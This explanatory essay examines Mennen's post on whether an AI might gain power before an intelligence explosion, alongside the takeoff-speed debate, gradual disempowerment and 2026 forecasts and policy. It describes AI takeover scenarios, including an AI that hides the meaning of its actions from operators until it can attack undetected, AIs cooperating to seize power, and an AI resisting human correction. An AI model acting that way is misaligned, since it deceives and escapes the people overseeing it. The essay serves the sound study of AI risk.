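A proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman is closer to Mennen's concern with the size of an AI's lead. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They warned that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

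David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements are fixed costs that big companies can absorb but that don't suit the many small custom models businesses use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September that AI companies could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of approvals. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

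The argument about costs is a good reason to exempt small models, but a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hardly affect them. Liability is a weak remedy for the catastrophe Mennen had in mind, since courts might not survive to award damages. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Companies that slow down on their own, as Sacks advises, would still face the competitive pressure that the letter's signatories described.

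Preventing an explosion would not by itself prevent a takeover. In case A of the earlier example, an AI could start an explosion after 3 years or take over without one after 5.6 years. If a restriction halved the growth of only its research skill, it could not start an explosion until 6 years had passed, so it could take over first. People would gain about two and a half years and face an AI with a smaller lead, but they would still have to contain or align it. Amodei's waiting period might work better, because it would delay the entire next model, including any skill at taking over.

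### Several AIs, or no takeover at all

A reader, Yosarian2, prompted Mennen's point about several AIs by commenting that a world without an intelligence explosion would probably have no singleton. If AI progress slowed or stalled at roughly the human level, companies would sell many such AIs worldwide for different purposes, and the risks would need a different response. Mennen called this gap in the post "an important oversight on my part".

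The paragraph Mennen then added describes a more dangerous world than the comment did. Yosarian2 had imagined AIs of roughly human ability, while Mennen described AIs that gain a decisive advantage over humans, though not necessarily over each other. A balance of power among the AIs might then do little to protect people. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a large population of AIs could seize power by cooperating even if none could do so alone.

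Yosarian2 suggested that enhanced humans might keep up with AIs for a while, and that teams of humans and AIs might also compete with AIs working alone. Such teams would protect human influence only while the humans added something that the AIs could not supply more cheaply.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what might happen after that, even if no AI tries to take power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to give them a say, but it would have much less reason if its taxes came from AI profits instead.

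Competition would push firms and governments to hand more work and decisions to AIs, and those that resisted would fall behind. People might stay rich while their influence shrank. In a worse case, AIs would outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs. Changes in one area would make changes in others harder to resist, because companies that profited from replacing people could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

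This seriously challenges Hanson's argument, because law, competition, norms and politics are the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken or turn against people. It also shows a limit to Mennen's advice, since containment does not help against AIs that people have willingly put in charge. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough either, because those designers would still be competing with one another.

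*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, which involve an abrupt, large-scale event, with "accumulative" ones. A sudden AI takeover is decisive whether or not an intelligence explosion comes first. On the accumulative path, smaller harms such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could continue through years of apparent prosperity. Neither account depends on which of Mennen's thresholds an AI crosses first. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on the everyday harms of AI also reduces existential risk.

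Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat technology as the main driver of events and underrate people's ability to change course. Both describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, but real societies also slow harmful trends through organised opposition and changes in public attitudes. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured, because the expectation of very advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

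The criticism is fair to a degree. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail, but they don't show that it must. The campaign to pace AI development is an example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind. So far it has produced a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. By early December, as VandeHei and Allen noted, it had led to no new laws or real enforcement.

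## How was the post received, and where does it stand in the debate over fast and slow takeoff?

### Readers' reactions

The post did fairly well on LessWrong but got little attention afterward. It drew 23 comments, and its score of 20 points is the twelfth highest among the site's posts from May 2017 and the highest among those about AI risk. The month's most popular post has 196 points.

In the top-rated comment, SoerenE pointed out Sotala's essay on the same subject, and Mennen then added a reference to it. SoerenE saw no substantial overlap between the two writers' points, and noted that Sotala had called the essay "Part 1" but never wrote another part.

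Most of the other commenters extended the argument. For example, turchin linked to a map of ways AI could cause human extinction and was turning it into an article. The thread on strategy games took up 14 of the 23 comments, six of which argued over whether the data firm Cambridge Analytica had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The commenter dogiv came closest to defending the usual view that an intelligence explosion would come before AI became an existential risk. Nobody disputed Mennen's premise that programming AIs might be unusually hard for AIs.

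Three days after the post appeared, a fortnightly digest of blog posts said it gave reasons why an intelligence explosion might not occur and why AI might be a problem anyway. That summary fits Krakovna's essay better than Mennen's, and it omits the question of whether the intelligence explosion or the danger from AI would come first. LessWrong lists no other page on the site that links to the post, and later writers on takeoff do not appear to have cited Mennen's post.

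### Speed and order

Mennen did not cite Hanson, Yudkowsky or Christiano, who had the best-known arguments about takeoff. They argued mostly about its speed, whereas the post is about order. An AI might take over before, during or after takeoff, so either speed can go with either order:

| | Explosion-first | Advantage-first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | An AI improves itself from human level to far beyond it within days, then takes over | An AI takes over while it is only moderately superhuman, then improves itself within days |
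| Slow takeoff | AIs do more and more of the work of building better AIs over several years, and one able to take over appears only near the end | AIs improve over several years, mainly through human research, and one becomes able to take over before any can outdo human AI researchers |

Mennen expected an AI to gain its advantage much more slowly without an intelligence explosion, so the post mostly concerns the bottom right-hand case.

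Writers also disagree about what "slow" means. AI Impacts cites Bostrom, who describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, and Christiano, who gives a definition that a takeoff of several years could meet.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on a blog in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's side. He expected AI to arrive gradually, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, as many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention would make others possible, just as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. If Hanson is right, one AI is unlikely to reach either of Mennen's thresholds far ahead of the rest, because its rivals would be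 improving too.

Christiano (2018) made the gradual view measurable in *Takeoff speeds* by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling it in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would transform the world economy rapidly.

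He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. If that AI is almost as useful, it will already have changed the world by the time the better one arrives. He similarly argued that there will be AIs that are mediocre at self-improvement before there are any that are great at it.

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff came from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants, which suggests that a small change in design can produce an enormous jump in ability. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly with AI.

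Yudkowsky was unconvinced. In a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would limit the effect of weaker systems. For instance, people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination.

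He also argued that a small improvement in an AI could abruptly change what it does. An AI that can hide from its operators 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, because it expects them to catch it, but it may attack once it is certain it can hide everything.

His analogy for self-improvement was a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average and grows if each produces 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and risen by about the same factor in the second. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI took a month, the same growth would take more than 800 years. AI progress would explode only if each generation improved much more on the last, or took far less time.

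Yudkowsky's remark most relevant to Mennen's argument is that an AI able to build nanomachines could very likely also set off an intelligence explosion, unless it accepted human correction. Mennen's example of the engineering route to power was molecular manufacturing. If molecular manufacturing takes the same general ability as AI research, an AI that can take over this way is probably at or near the threshold for an intelligence explosion. It might still take over first, but only by choice or because it could not align a successor. The objection is weaker against Mennen's other route, exploiting an unnoticed vulnerability, and against Sotala's biological attack, since a narrower skill might be enough for either.

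In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to expect AIs to improve themselves extremely fast before they could make superhuman contributions to other fields. Christiano considered this mostly unjustified. He expected AIs to improve AI much as people do, through research and development, and to get better at it gradually. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

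Christiano therefore shared Mennen's doubts about explosion-first but did not argue for advantage-first. He thought an AI was very unlikely to overpower an unprepared world with nanotechnology, because other AIs would already have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human technology. He also doubted that AIs could hide their abilities for long, because training favours systems that do impressive things.

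Christiano still wasn't confident that people would stay in control. He thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI having a large impact. He thought AIs might go from working only in research and development to controlling everything, including killer robots, in less than a year.

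*Soft-hard takeoff*, a set of notes on the debate from Issawiki, suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky may contradict each other less than they seem to. Christiano's claim is mainly about the world before AI reaches the point where a fast takeoff could begin, while Yudkowsky's is about what happens after that point.

Issawiki also quotes Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology. Drexler found it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI without first having AI that could be strategically decisive in the hands of clever, well-resourced people. He expected any fast takeoff to happen in a world already far into a slow one.

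Drexler's order resembles advantage-first, except that people hold the advantage. Mennen compared an AI's abilities with humanity's and did not consider that a government or company might take over with the help of an AI that could not take over alone. People could become able to do this well before an AI crossed either of Mennen's thresholds.

Another researcher quoted in the notes, Owen Cotton-Barratt, came closer to Mennen's idea of uneven skills. He expected that the first AIs able to decisively change the course of events would reason about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, evaluates the consequences of its moves but does not model the physical world. Cotton-Barratt still worried that some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving AI to cause serious problems.

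### Could one project win a slow takeoff?

Some readers of Christiano inferred that a slow takeoff would give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, since rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* ("soft" means slow). He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

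Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has sometimes been enough to conquer the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. An AI company might build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Secrets can last that long. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to make its first atomic bomb.

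Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a year, that lead shrinks to less than four months, and the company would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

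The company would speed up as well, but that may not preserve its lead. If 90% of its new ideas come from public discoveries, most of what speeds it up also helps its rivals. Faster progress would then shrink the company's lead almost as much as it shrinks the lead it needs.

Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely the more widely progress is spread. This supports Mennen's expectation that a slower path would probably produce several powerful AIs instead of one. But Kokotajlo thought that a corporation with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, which would help the leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would be enough.

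Christiano accepted that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the US government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism, not fighting a war against it. In the scenarios he had in mind, the company's own AIs had usually taken it over first. An AI following this route would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world at first, because it could use the power of the institutions it captured.

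### A fast takeoff without a feedback loop

Some later accounts of AI risk do not depend on an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists an explosion as one way superhuman AI could become able to destroy humanity rapidly, and extraordinary skill at designing technology and strategic scheming as another.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might work like a brain, argued in 2025 that even a very fast takeoff could happen without an AI improving itself. He does not expect large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, ever to reach superintelligence. He expects somebody to discover a simpler and far more efficient way of learning, like the one he thinks the human brain uses.

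In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would then be low, and intelligence would rise steeply without extra research effort. Byrnes guessed that after the new kind of AI first did something impressive, it would need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, which might take anywhere from almost no time to two years. An AI excellent at AI research could speed up the last part, but he thought the critical period would be over by then. He thought Yudkowsky and Christiano had both missed this point.

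In Byrnes's scenario, an AI could become able to take over without a prior intelligence explosion, but most of Mennen's practical advice would fail. The AI would be far more capable than people, so containment would probably be hopeless. People would also have little warning, and could not safely wait until the last minute to work on the problem.

Readers challenged several of Byrnes's premises. He had argued that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple because its design fits into a small genome. One reader objected that brains are messier than language models and are therefore poor evidence for a simpler kind of AI. Another questioned his guess that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI at human level. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of such a card. This estimate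 assumes that an AI needs about one parameter per connection, and nobody knows whether it does.

Another reply was that weaker AIs might make the world harder to conquer. If AIs that could manipulate people and hack moderately well were already common, people might have built better defences by the time a stronger AI appeared.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming tools. The recent acceleration at Anthropic counts against this prediction, since language models probably account for most of it. Someone could still discover a more efficient design, possibly with the help of those models.

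### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters now disagree mostly about whether an intelligence explosion is a few years away or further off. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a podcast debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AIs to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year.

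The two agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Their question combined an intelligence explosion with expert-level skill in every field, so their answers do not show which they expected first.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. A reader objected that someone who used AI in a real job would see no sign of this. Patel conceded that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but still expects self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. On this view, AIs might become good enough at AI research to improve themselves while still poor at much other work, which is nearly the reverse of Mennen's guess.

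Christiano's latest forecast is more alarming than his reputation as a believer in slow takeoff would suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, on the current course, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. He wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

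This forecast is hard to reconcile with the definition he gave in 2018. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 would come before the four-year doubling that marks a slow takeoff. The takeoff could still count as slow, but only if output then doubled over four years before it doubled in one. Until the superintelligence appeared, economic growth would have looked much as Yudkowsky predicted.
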